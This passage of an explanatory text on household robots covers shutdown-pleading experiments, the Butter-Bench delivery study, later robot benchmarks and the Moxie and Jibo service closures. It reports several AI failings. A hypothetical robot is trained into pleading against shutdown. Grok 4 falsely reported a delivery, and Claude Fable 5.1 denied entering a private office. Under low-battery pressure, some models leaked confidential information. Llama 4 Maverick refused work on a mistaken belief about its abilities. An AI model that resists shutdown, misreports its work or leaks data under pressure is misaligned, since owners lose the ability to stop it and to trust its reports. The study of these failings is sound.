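The researchers measured the time from the order until the dial reached "off".

| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor suggestions** | 11.8 seconds (11 people) | 17.7 seconds (11 people) |
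| **Good suggestions** | 15.3 seconds (8 people) | 34.5 seconds (8 people) |

All 38 participants eventually switched the robot off, but they took about three times as long when it was agreeable and intelligent as when it was disagreeable and unintelligent. Nearly all of that time passed before they touched the dial, since turning it took less than two seconds on average in every group. KAZU (2013), a Californian radio station, reported that some participants argued with the robot. Christoph Bartneck recalled people telling it that they were sorry but it had to be done, "But then they still wouldn't do it."

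The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded 11 of the 49 participants, seven of them because a software error had given them the same game repeatedly. The group with the agreeable, intelligent robot had eight people, and their times varied so much that the true average for that robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results.

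The experiment also can't show how much difference the begging made, because every version of iCat begged. Some people may have hesitated because they had heard that the robot's memory would disappear forever, and deleting a good Mastermind partner for no obvious reason seems wasteful even if the robot feels nothing.

Bartneck and colleagues conclude that designers should make robots intelligent and agreeable so that people perceive them as alive. That may be good advice for a robot games partner, but a household would be better off with a vacuum cleaner that nobody hesitates to switch off, since someone may need to stop it before it sucks up a necklace.

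### Why a businesslike robot's plea delayed people longest

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. As in the iCat experiment, a hidden experimenter controlled the robot.

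The interaction was social for some participants, with jokes and personal remarks. If someone chose pizza, the robot might say that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. For others the interaction was functional, and the robot noted their choice and moved on. Afterwards, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" to half of them and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again.

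Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with only one of the 42 whose robot did not object. The objection clearly had an effect, but the sample was small, so the true share of people who would leave an objecting robot on could be anywhere from about 17% to 46%. Whether the robot had been social or functional made no significant difference to this choice.

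The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose. Two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection.

Among the people who did try to switch the robot off, the average hesitation was as follows.

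| | Silent robot | Objecting robot |
|---|---|---|
| **After a functional interaction** | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| **After a social interaction** | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |

People hesitated longest before switching off the businesslike robot that objected, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected them to hesitate longest over the social one. They suggest that the plea clashed with the businesslike robot's earlier behavior. It had recorded answers for ten minutes without expressing any feelings, then said it was afraid of the dark, and people needed time to make sense of this. Those who had heard the social robot talk about pizza and its birthday were already used to personal remarks, so its plea was easier to take in.

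The stress ratings suggest that people hesitated longer with the functional robot more from puzzlement than from distress. They liked this robot less, and people who liked the robot less reported less stress afterwards. Curiosity may also have contributed to the hesitation, since the objection delayed people who were enthusiastic about technology but had little effect on others.

The averages leave out people who never tried to switch the robot off, who may have been the most reluctant. If more of them met the social robot than the functional one, the social robot's average would be misleadingly short. The times after the functional robot's plea also varied enormously, so a few people who waited a long time could account for much of the difference. Another team would need to repeat the result before designers relied on it.

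If it holds up, giving a plain appliance one emotional line could be more disruptive than giving it a chatty personality. An owner would certainly notice if a vacuum cleaner that had never spoken in a year of use begged not to be switched off.

The hesitation times from the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Bartneck and colleagues included the time that iCat spent begging, while Horstmann and colleagues started timing after the robot's objection and stopped at the first push of the button. Neither experiment shows what happens at home, where someone might switch the same robot off every night and learn that it comes back on in the morning.

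### Scripted pleas and learned ones

Researchers wrote Nao's plea to be left on and built it into the procedure, so it wasn't evidence that the robot wanted to stay on. Nao would have said any other line they gave it, and any device with a loudspeaker could play the same recording.

A machine without feelings could still have an aim of its own, in the limited, practical sense that it does whatever its experience suggests will keep it running. One way to distinguish it from a machine that only plays a recorded plea is to change the situation. The machine with the recording plays it on cue and does nothing more. A robot that aims to stay on might drive out of reach when begging didn't work, or stop begging if it learned that the switch was disconnected.

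Training could produce such an aim by accident. Suppose a robot earns one point for each room it cleans, and its owner goes to switch it off with two rooms left. If owners behave like Horstmann and colleagues' participants, a robot that stays silent has about a 2% chance of being left on, worth 0.05 of a point on average, while one that pleads has about a 30% chance, worth 0.6 of a point. Training that rewards points would favour pleading, even though nobody had written a plea or wanted one.

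This example assumes that the robot can speak and learns from what its owner does next. A company could remove the advantage by leaving interrupted jobs out of the score, but then a robot doing a job badly might score better by annoying its owner into switching it off.

An owner can't easily tell by listening whether a robot's plea to stay on is scripted or learned, because both kinds could use the same words in the same frightened voice. The company can find out by checking whether the line appears in the robot's script and whether the robot pleads more often after pleading has worked. Either way, the sensible response for the owner is to switch the robot off when it needs to be off.

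### A switch, a reason and a remedy

A physical off switch should cut power to the wheels, brushes and arms without relying on the robot's software. It then works even if the internet is down, the robot has misheard an order or its language model is generating objections. A voice command is a useful addition, but it depends on the software that may have gone wrong.

The switch also needs to be easy to use. Nao shuts down only if someone holds its button down, and a short press makes it give a status report instead. The experimenter had explained this at the start, and the participants were mostly students in a quiet room, yet 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed help. A household robot should have a large, obvious off button that works on the first press, so that a grandparent can stop it if a scarf gets caught in its brush.

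People take longer to switch off a robot that pleads to stay on. In the experiment, they hesitated for an average of 4.3 seconds when the functional robot was silent and 14.4 seconds when it pleaded. A vacuum cleaner moving at 30 centimetres a second would travel about 1.3 metres in the shorter time and about 4.3 metres in the longer, which is far enough to cross a kitchen. People would probably react faster in an emergency than in an experiment, but there is no good reason to make them argue with the robot first. Designers can leave out objections altogether. If switching off would lose something important, the robot can say so once in a neutral voice, for example "I haven't saved the new map."

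Cutting the power instantly isn't always safe. A humanoid such as Voxel could fall over, and a robot arm could drop a pan of hot soup. Such machines may need to lower themselves or put things down first, under a simple controller that the language model can't override. Some owners also rely on a robot to remind them about medicine or call for help after a fall. These owners should be able to stop the robot moving while keeping the reminders and alarm on.

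Owners can use an off switch to stop a robot from doing something unwanted, but not to make it mop the floor. When it declines to mop, they need to know why and how to fix the problem. "I can't mop because there's a toy in front of the fridge. Please pick it up" is better than "Sorry, I can't do that", and much better than a sulky noise, because the owner knows what to do next and can check whether the toy is there.

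A robot trained for approval may learn to hide its failures, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with bookings, so it is worth insisting on reasons for declining an order that people can check. For example, an owner can see whether a toy is in front of the fridge but can't check a robot's claim that it is "not in the mood".

When a robot explains why it refused an order, people could also use the explanation to talk it into something dangerous. Anyone who knows that Nao stopped because of the drop can promise to catch it. Trusting that promise may be an acceptable risk if the robot would only get scratched, but if a baby is on the floor, the robot should look for itself before it accepts that someone has moved her.

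A household robot could keep a short record, stored on the device, of every order it didn't complete and the check that stopped it. If the record said "waiting for conversation", the owner would know that the robot had been withholding work. A repairer could tell from twenty entries for a jammed brush that what looked like sulking was a mechanical fault. People could still read the record if the company closed its server, which might leave the robot unable to explain anything aloud.

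## A language model in charge of a wheeled delivery robot

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, kept this kind of record when it put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter. The task comes from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a robot is dismayed to learn that its purpose is to pass butter. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that most attempts failed. The logs show what each model was trying to do at the time, so readers can tell whether a delivery failed because the model misread the map or because it decided not to go.

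### A planner, a controller and a tray

Many newer robots divide their work between two programs. A planner, usually a language model, chooses the next action, and a controller turns it into movements of the wheels, joints and fingers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) uses the example of putting a moka pot on the stove. The planner might choose "pick up pot" and then "place on stove" from a list of skills, while the controller determines how to grip the handle. In some robots, a single trained program instead turns camera images and the user's instruction directly into motor commands.

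When a robot fails to put a pot on the stove, the planner may have chosen the wrong step or the controller may have let the handle slip. Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test only the planner, so they chose a robot that barely needs a controller, the TurtleBot 4. This research robot is built on iRobot's Create 3 base and looks like a robot vacuum cleaner with equipment on top, though it doesn't vacuum. It has a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, and its own software maps the rooms, avoids obstacles and drives to any point the planner picks.

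The language model worked in a loop. It received the latest images and a map, reasoned in writing about what to do, and chose one action, such as driving forward, turning, taking a photograph, waiting, docking or sending someone a message. The robot then carried out the action, and the model received the result.

Sharrock and colleagues tested large language models to find out how good a planner could be at the time. Robotics companies generally use much smaller models as planners because they respond faster.

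### Six delivery tasks

The researchers tested six models on six tasks, running each task five times per model. Three people also did the tasks by steering the robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

| Task | What the robot had to do | Successful runs by the models (of 30) | Success rate for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find some parcels near the exit | 19 | 100% |
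| Identify | Say which parcel probably contained butter | 13 | 100% |
| Notice an absence | Realise that the person had moved, then ask or keep looking | 0 | 100% |
| Wait | Let the person take the butter before going back to charge | 3 | 67% |
| Plan a route | Reach the kitchen in moves of no more than 4 metres | 6 | 100% |
| Whole delivery | Collect butter in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes | 8 | 100% |

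The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its runs, while people averaged 95%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini ER 1.5 27%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. All six models are now old, so these scores only show how models performed in 2025.

With only five runs per task, the ranking of the models means little. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11, so one more success for Claude would have tied them. But the gap between the models and the people is much too large to be due to chance.

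Some of the individual scores are also misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 planned a route successfully in three runs out of five, but the researchers attributed this to luck. The models kept picking points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls, and after enough failed moves the robot could drift around the corner. In the identification task, the same model tentatively identified the right bag, but turned too far while trying to get a closer look and got lost. This counted as a failure, although looking again when unsure is usually useful in a robot that might be carrying someone's medicine.

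Training a model specifically to reason about physical space didn't help much. Gemini ER 1.5, which had this training, scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked so many questions that it failed three of its five whole deliveries.

### Butter delivered, butter still on the tray

The models did worst at the tasks that required attention to a person. In all 30 runs of the absence task, they failed to detect that the person who had asked for the butter had left the place marked on the map.

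The models also rarely waited for anyone to take the butter. In one run, Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and six seconds later sent the robot to its dock, before anyone could have confirmed the delivery. In a successful run, Claude Opus 4.1 told the recipient that the robot would leave once they had taken the butter, and then waited.

Someone who got Grok 4's message would have read good news but received no butter. The result is much like that of the chatbot that reported failed bookings as successes, but Grok 4 doesn't seem to have been hiding a failure, because it apparently treated arriving as the same thing as delivering.

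The instructions may have made this mistake more likely. They told the models that the office was very busy and that they should ask questions only when necessary. People also found waiting the hardest task, and Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge that their messaging system was difficult even for human operators. (They give the human success rate as 67% in their results, but as 50% for tasks that needed confirmation when they discuss the study's limits.)

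A rude vacuum cleaner can usually still do its job. A delivery robot that rudely leaves too soon also fails at its job, because the person hasn't yet taken the butter.

A newer test, *LUDIUS* (2026), examines social skills like these in a simulated household whose residents react to what the robot does. In one episode, a resident called Lily asks for water if the robot points out that a drink is wine, but takes the cup without a word if the robot just hands it to her. A robot that reconsidered only after a complaint would not find out that she would rather have water.

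### Declining because it had no arms

Llama 4 Maverick declined some attempts on the grounds that the robot had no arms. The researchers had mentioned this in the model's instructions, but they had also explained that the robot could carry things people put on its tray. A better reply would have been "Please put the butter on my tray."

The model refused because it was mistaken about what the robot could do, and the logs contain no evidence that it was unwilling to help. Correcting this kind of mistake should get the job done, but correction should make no difference if a robot is withholding work for attention.

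An owner could test this by putting the butter on the tray and repeating the order. If the robot sets off, the problem was probably a mistaken belief about its abilities. If it gives a new reason for refusing, there may be another cause, although a poor model might also make a second mistake. Llama 4 Maverick also had trouble using the robot's tools and would probably have failed many of the deliveries it declined.

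The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Before the researchers told the models that the robot had wheels, a model would try to drive it down the stairs. Telling them fixed this, but the models still confused stairs with ramps. One model, trying to warn people about some stairs, moved closer to photograph them and drove the robot off the edge. To someone watching, the attempted warning would have looked reckless.

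The request to pass the butter echoes a line from *Rick and Morty*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with the cartoon robot's dialogue. It then added, "I'm not that robot, but I can help with other things!" and didn't do the task. An owner who wanted the butter might not appreciate the reference. This is the clearest case in the study of a performance replacing a chore, although nobody had designed the robot to play that character. The scene was presumably in the model's training text.

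### Stuck at 19%

The best-known incident happened while Andon Labs was still developing the test. The robot's battery was running down, its charging dock malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the same instruction to redock.

The model's first replies were sensible. It reported that docking had timed out and the battery was at 19%, and suggested checking the dock's power and clearing the area around it. More than twenty attempts later, it was writing about an existential crisis, inventing therapy notes for a robot with "docking anxiety" and composing a musical about its situation. It also quoted HAL's line "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave" from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

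The robot tried to dock and failed because the dock was broken. It didn't refuse, despite what the line from HAL suggests, and it would have failed even if the model had written only error codes. The theatrical text did make the logs less useful, because someone reading only the later entries would have had to search through jokes to find out that the dock needed attention.

The repetition may help explain the text. A language model continues the text it is given, and this one had page after page of identical orders and failed attempts. Once it had written one joke about being stuck, it could easily have followed it with a bigger one. It could also imitate the many stories people have written about robots breaking down. As with a chatbot's expressions of distress, we can't tell from the words whether it felt anything.

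This happened once, with a model that was already old when the paper appeared, and Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce it with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but wrote nothing like the earlier monologue. In a household robot, a simple rule outside the language model could also prevent it. For example, the robot could stop after three failed attempts to dock and ask someone to check the dock.

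The incident gave the researchers the idea of using a low battery to pressure other models. They made the models believe that the charger was broken and offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a photograph of the laptop, possibly without understanding that the information on it was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but gave the laptop's exact location. The researchers report no comparison with a fully charged robot, so it isn't clear whether the low battery affected either model's behaviour.

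### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot has to bring someone their reading glasses. It must find the glasses, pick them up, find the person, hand them over and confirm that the person has them. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So the robot brings the glasses only about 59% of the time, even though each step usually works. Longer jobs are worse.

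| Success rate for each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A robot can do much better if it notices and retries failed steps. With one retry per step, at the same 90% chance, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 95% of the time. This only works if the failure is reversible and the robot can tell that it has happened. The robot can pick up dropped glasses, for example, if they haven't broken. But a robot that reports a delivery and leaves six seconds later can't retry if the delivery failed.

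The steps of a real task are rarely independent. In Butter-Bench, only 3 of 30 runs passed the waiting test, but 8 of 30 completed the whole delivery, which required two confirmations. A model that waits properly in the kitchen will probably wait at the desk too. The whole delivery also allowed up to ten clarifying questions and had no limit on how far the robot could drive in one move. Multiplying the scores for separate tasks can therefore underestimate success on the complete job, so it is better to test that as well.

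Some long jobs don't depend on every step succeeding. A robot that folds 95% of T-shirts properly will fold all 20 in a basket only about 36% of the time, but on average it misfolds just one, which the owner can refold in a few seconds. In a delivery, however, one failed step can mean that nothing arrives.

### Laundry, bedrooms and kitchens in 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI assessed household robots in February 2026. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked for the best performance on each chore by any robot working without a human operator.

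| Chore | What robots had done | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, and harder items such as jeans with 75% | A commercial service for the full range of ordinary clothes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Put away loose items and made beds, including in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Loaded dishwashers, wiped surfaces and put things in cupboards | One robot that could do the whole job |

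Rivière and Denain rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as validated in the laboratory, and kitchen cleaning as having significant limits even there. The laundry figures come from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. DYNA Robotics did better with napkins, which are simpler to fold than a family's inside-out jumpers and odd socks because they are flat and much alike. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins over 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help.

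The robots were generally two to ten times slower than people, which matters little if the owner can leave them to it.

Tuesday Labs also promises that Voxel will look after plants. Rivière and Denain describe a demonstration in which a Unitree G1, the humanoid that Voxel's prototype is based on, watered plants somewhat randomly, pouring water on leaves and spilling some on the floor. The same robot could water plants more carefully with different software. They also suggest that there might be a large market for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability at around $20,000, which is Voxel's estimated price.

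Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Both this figure and a 95% success rate for T-shirts can be true, since results depend heavily on which tasks researchers choose. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a test of 42 simulated tasks that the language model GPT-6 Astra briefly led because it was very good at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging digits to make the largest number. It struggled with precise movements, and might have lost first place if the test had included a few more tasks of that kind.

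Progress has also surprised some people who design these tests. The creator of one household challenge said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots can now use a key, for example. But a robot can beat a challenge and still be unreliable. According to Rivière and Denain, the company's robots succeeded at the challenge's tasks only about 52% of the time on average, and the company hadn't shown them opening other locks.

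### Newer planners, clumsy hands

Language models improved considerably after Butter-Bench. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes *HomeBody*, a Stanford and Caltech project in which GPT-6 Astra directed a humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot threw away spoiled milk, found someone's tablets in a drawer and handed them over. When its hand missed an object, it tried another grip or moved, and if that failed, the model made a new plan. Retrying like this stops small errors from adding up. But the team had shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stood still while the model worked out what to do, and its finger motors overheated during longer use.

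*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a broader test from November 2026, in which models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, the models could practise five times and keep their notes and code before facing ten new scenes. The best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher attempts, they put only five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

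The robot's hands were a persistent problem. Even when it moved a box successfully, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. Butter-Bench avoided this problem by using a tray, so a model could score perfectly and still be very bad at loading a dishwasher.

Navigation in real buildings isn't solved either. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) asked several models to walk a four-legged robot once around an office using only its camera, and all of them failed. They missed turns, or continued as if the robot had turned a corner when it hadn't. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped the robot. These models were older than the best ones in the warehouse test, but a simulated warehouse may also be easier to navigate than a corridor with reflections and a rubbish bin.

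Berman and colleagues also found that a planner can make a good controller perform worse. In simulated kitchen tasks, language models did far better when they supervised a trained controller than when they moved the arm themselves. But on familiar tasks the controller did better still without supervision, because the models kept changing moves that would have worked. The strongest models did help on new tasks that the controller couldn't do alone. A household robot might therefore do best with a planner that mostly leaves routine jobs to the controller.

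Language models that behave well in conversation don't reliably do so when they control a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five recent Claude models on everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected it had gone in. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these aren't everyday rates. But the denials suggest that an owner shouldn't rely on a robot's account of where it has been.

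### Orange juice in the plant

If robots still make so many mistakes, it matters whether people stop following a robot when it makes one. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on this at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a real home that researchers use for studies.

Forty people aged 19 to 60 came to the house one at a time, supposedly to make lunch with a friend, but found the friend's robot there instead. For some participants, the robot moved smoothly and did what they selected, while for the others it sometimes went the wrong way and carried out a selection incorrectly.

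Once people had seen how well the robot worked, it made four odd requests. It asked them to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. Then it invited them to look up a recipe on the friend's laptop and gave them the password.

People who met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to follow its requests as people who met the working one. The experiment had only 40 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but most people who noticed the faults still went along with the robot's requests.

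Participants later explained their decisions in writing. Twenty-six of the 40 gave explanations that the researchers classed as "autopilot", such as finding a request odd but following the instructions anyway. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment or said they wouldn't normally have acted that way.

The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* said that the vast majority of people "will blindly follow a robot's requests". That goes too far, because participants could reasonably assume that a university wouldn't let them do serious harm, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. The requests also varied in seriousness, since looking up a recipe on a friend's laptop is much less drastic than throwing out their post. People at home might refuse to throw out their own letters.

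The experiment shows that asking people whether they trust a robot is a poor way to predict what they will do. Some participants distrusted the robot and poured the juice anyway.

A likeable robot makes this even harder. Salem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found a humanoid robot more human and more likeable when it occasionally made the wrong gesture, even though it was less reliable. People may therefore like a clumsy robot partly because it is clumsy, just as some Roomba owners saw character in their robot when it missed a spot.

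People can learn little about a robot's competence from its manner, because different parts of the machine usually control the two. A pleasant voice depends on the speech software, while finding the right drawer depends on the planner's model of the room, and opening it depends on the controller and the hand. A company can quickly give a robot a pleasant voice without improving its grip. If the same language model handles both speech and planning, training it for warmth may make it less accurate.

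The University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions* describes a later project based on the idea that people may ignore an annoying robot's alerts or switch it off. *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* describes a preliminary study in which Menon had 30 people work on puzzles such as sudoku while a robot warned them about hazards in the house. The robot either behaved in a socially credible way or broke social norms. If people ignore the rude robot when it correctly reports a pan on fire, its manner has made it less safe.

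Companies therefore have good reason to make warnings pleasant enough for people to heed, but people also need a way to check the warnings. Salem and colleagues give the example of a faulty robot that repeatedly reminds someone with dementia to take the same dose of medicine. That person might take it every time without thinking, especially if the robot asked politely. A locked dispenser that released each dose only once would protect them even if they trusted the robot completely.

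## Moxie and Jibo: when the company ends the service

A robot can also lose its abilities while its planner, controller and wheels all still work. Moxie, a talking robot for children, depended on servers that its maker paid for, and in December 2024 the maker ran out of money. A free software project and a new owner each got some Moxies working again, but the new owner later closed too.

### A children's robot that needed new material

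The American company Embodied launched Moxie in 2020 for children aged about 5 to 10. The robot was about 30 centimetres tall, with a soft blue body and large green eyes. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe in *I don't Want You to Die* how it used play to help children practise taking turns, making eye contact and managing their feelings. They report that it held more than 4 million conversations and reached tens of thousands of American families.

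Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, knew that children often love a robot and then lose interest, as many adults did with Karotz. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, the company had 20 people writing activities and expected to have 12 weeks' worth ready at launch and eventually a full year's worth. This was a sensible way to keep children interested, but it meant Embodied had to keep paying for writers and servers long after a family had bought its robot.

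Embodied advertised that 71% of children improved their social skills with Moxie. Inc. Russia notes that reviews of research on social robots for autistic children cite small samples and too little data to establish a lasting benefit. It also describes two brothers in New York. Ten-year-old Xander told Moxie about Minecraft and his toy collection, but his older brother, Aidan, found it annoying because it handled his speech poorly and paused too long between replies.

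### What Embodied told families

Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported on 10 December that Embodied was closing and that owners of its $799 Moxie robot would get no refunds. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* said that a lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. The servers would probably stop within days, and every interactive function would stop with them. The parent app, repairs and customer support would also end.

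If Embodied was sold, it would try to refund customers who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, some of them as a holiday present. Families paying in instalments would have to contact their lender. Embodied also provided a letter from the Global Robotics Lab, the laboratory in Moxie's backstory, to help parents tell their children what was happening.

*What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Longreads, 2026) excerpts Sara Harrison's August 2026 report on the aftermath for MIT Technology Review. The excerpt quotes a child wailing "I don't want her to leave" in a TikTok video. One parent described an autistic child as devastated, and another hoped to have a couple of days to say goodbye. In Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, a Viennese psychologist named Kern said that any break in routine is enormously stressful for autistic people,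 so a replacement robot wouldn't solve the problem.

The videos show that some children were very upset, but not how many. Yang and colleagues searched three social media platforms for clips of the shutdown and found only 11 different ones, and few parents would film a child who wasn't upset.

Yang and colleagues edited four clips of distressed children into a four-minute film, showed it to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. People named the company most often, but also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether Moxie's service should have to continue. Those who opposed this requirement mentioned business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. The split is more striking than the blame because everyone had just watched children cry.

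The child who didn't want Moxie to leave spoke as if Moxie had a choice. The company withdrew the service, but a five-year-old can easily mistake that for a refusal by Moxie and wonder what they did wrong.

### OpenMoxie and the second owner

Embodied said in its notice that nobody could reproduce the cloud services locally, but ten days after the Axios report, it announced a plan to do roughly that. AppleInsider's *moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* describes OpenMoxie, a program written by Embodied's technical director, Justin Beghtol, that would run on a computer in the owner's home and replace the company's servers.

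Embodied's letter *OpenMoxie Release* set 30 January 2025 as the latest date for the servers to close. Families had up to seven weeks from the first news, much longer than the few days Embodied had predicted. But they had to install an update on the robot before the deadline and then set up OpenMoxie themselves. Embodied offered no support or warranty and referred questions to a Reddit forum.

According to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project, the owner needs a computer on the same wireless network as the robot and a paid OpenAI account, and has to type several commands into a terminal. Daily missions, reading and an exercise game still work, but some newer activities, such as Ocean Explorer and Story Maker, are missing. Parents lose their app, but they can remove activities their child dislikes and write simple conversations, which is more control than most robot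 owners get.

A simpler option appeared in 2025, when Kush Taneja acquired the rights to Moxie. The new company, Moxie Robots, offered to reactivate existing robots for $39 a month or $348 a year. Two years at the annual rate would cost $696, nearly as much as the robot's original price. Owners had to wait for an activation code but could move up the waiting list by sharing the news with friends and family. About 5% of robots had missed an update in 2022 and couldn't be reactivated unless someone opened them up and installed new software.

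The new company had not received Embodied's data, so it warned families that a reactivated Moxie would not remember their child or any past conversation.

Xander and his father were among those who tried the new version. Inc. Russia reports, without giving a date, that the second company later announced it was also closing and told owners to delete their data and move to OpenMoxie.

### One question, from microphone to reply

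When a child asked Moxie what octopuses eat, the robot encrypted the audio and sent it to a cloud provider, whose software turned it into text and sent the text back, according to Embodied's product page. For an open question like this one, a language model then had to compose an answer. OpenMoxie uses a model on OpenAI's servers for this step, and Embodied's arrangement was presumably similar. The robot then spoke the answer and moved its face to match.

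Three different losses can interrupt this sequence: the home's internet connection, the subscription or the company.

| Step | No internet | No subscription | No company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the child's voice | Works | Works | Works |
| Turning speech into text | Stops | Company can block it | Stops, but OpenMoxie can replace it |
| Composing an answer | Stops | Company can block it | Stops, but OpenMoxie can replace it |
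| Speaking and moving the face | Nothing to say | Nothing to say | Nothing to say without OpenMoxie |
| Remembering past conversations | Out of reach | Company decides | Lost when the new owner took over |

The subscription column applies to the second owner, whose list of questions and answers doesn't mention any function that works without a subscription.

OpenMoxie lets a family keep using Moxie without Embodied, but they still need an internet connection to send the child's words to OpenAI. The family then depends on OpenAI instead of Embodied. OpenAI is easier to replace, since anyone with the skills can change OpenMoxie's code to use a different supplier or software on the home computer.

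Embodied said that Moxie analysed video of the child's expression on the robot itself and never sent the video anywhere. That was good for privacy, but it didn't keep any activity going when the service ended. A robot that detects a smile can do little in response without the software that chooses its next sentence. Buyers who ask whether a robot "works locally" therefore need to know whether every step does, from reading the child's expression to choosing a reply.

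### Hearing the news from Jibo

Jibo, an earlier talking robot of about the same height, had a round screen for a face and wriggled as it chatted and played music. In March 2019, about 18 months after its launch, Jibo told its owners that its servers would be shutting down. It gave no date, according to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, which quotes a letter to Jibo from an owner called Maddy. She wrote that she would have saved it and its company if she'd had enough money.

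Christal White, a marketing director in Texas, had been less devoted. Jibo had interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband were thinking of moving it to the guest bedroom when it told them its servers would be shut down. "My heart broke," she said in an Associated Press story carried by TRT World, comparing Jibo to an annoying dog that you realize you loved all along. She resembles the occasional Roomba users in Switzerland, who wouldn't have bought the robot but wanted to keep the one they had.

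A spoken farewell probably affects people more than an email does, although White might have felt the same after reading one. In an email, the company announces a business decision under its own name, gives the reason and can list what to do next. A robot that announces its own end, in the voice that told jokes at breakfast, sounds like a dying friend, even though somebody at the company wrote those words too.

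The robot's announcement also reaches different people than an email does. Parents can read an email after bedtime and decide what to tell their children, but a robot may tell whoever is in the room, so a child may hear the news first. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a kinder order, in which a Moxie said goodbye to an owner who had already learned of the closure by email.

People can associate a robot's shutdown with death even without a spoken goodbye. In *It was Tragic* (2025), people watched an industrial robot make a movement as it switched off. They interpreted the movement socially and had very negative associations with it, related to dying. The researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, so these associations may not have lasted. But an industrial robot has no face and no history with a family, and the researchers expect a more human-looking robot to have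 a stronger effect.

A robot's sad farewell can also help a company raise money. Popular Science reports that some parents offered to pay far more for a subscription than Embodied had considered charging, and that some allegedly suggested buying the company. Rebaudengo's toaster had prompted similar offers. There is no sign that Embodied wrote Moxie's goodbye to raise money, but a company in financial trouble could have its robot ask a child to help save it.

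### A pet feeder with no personality

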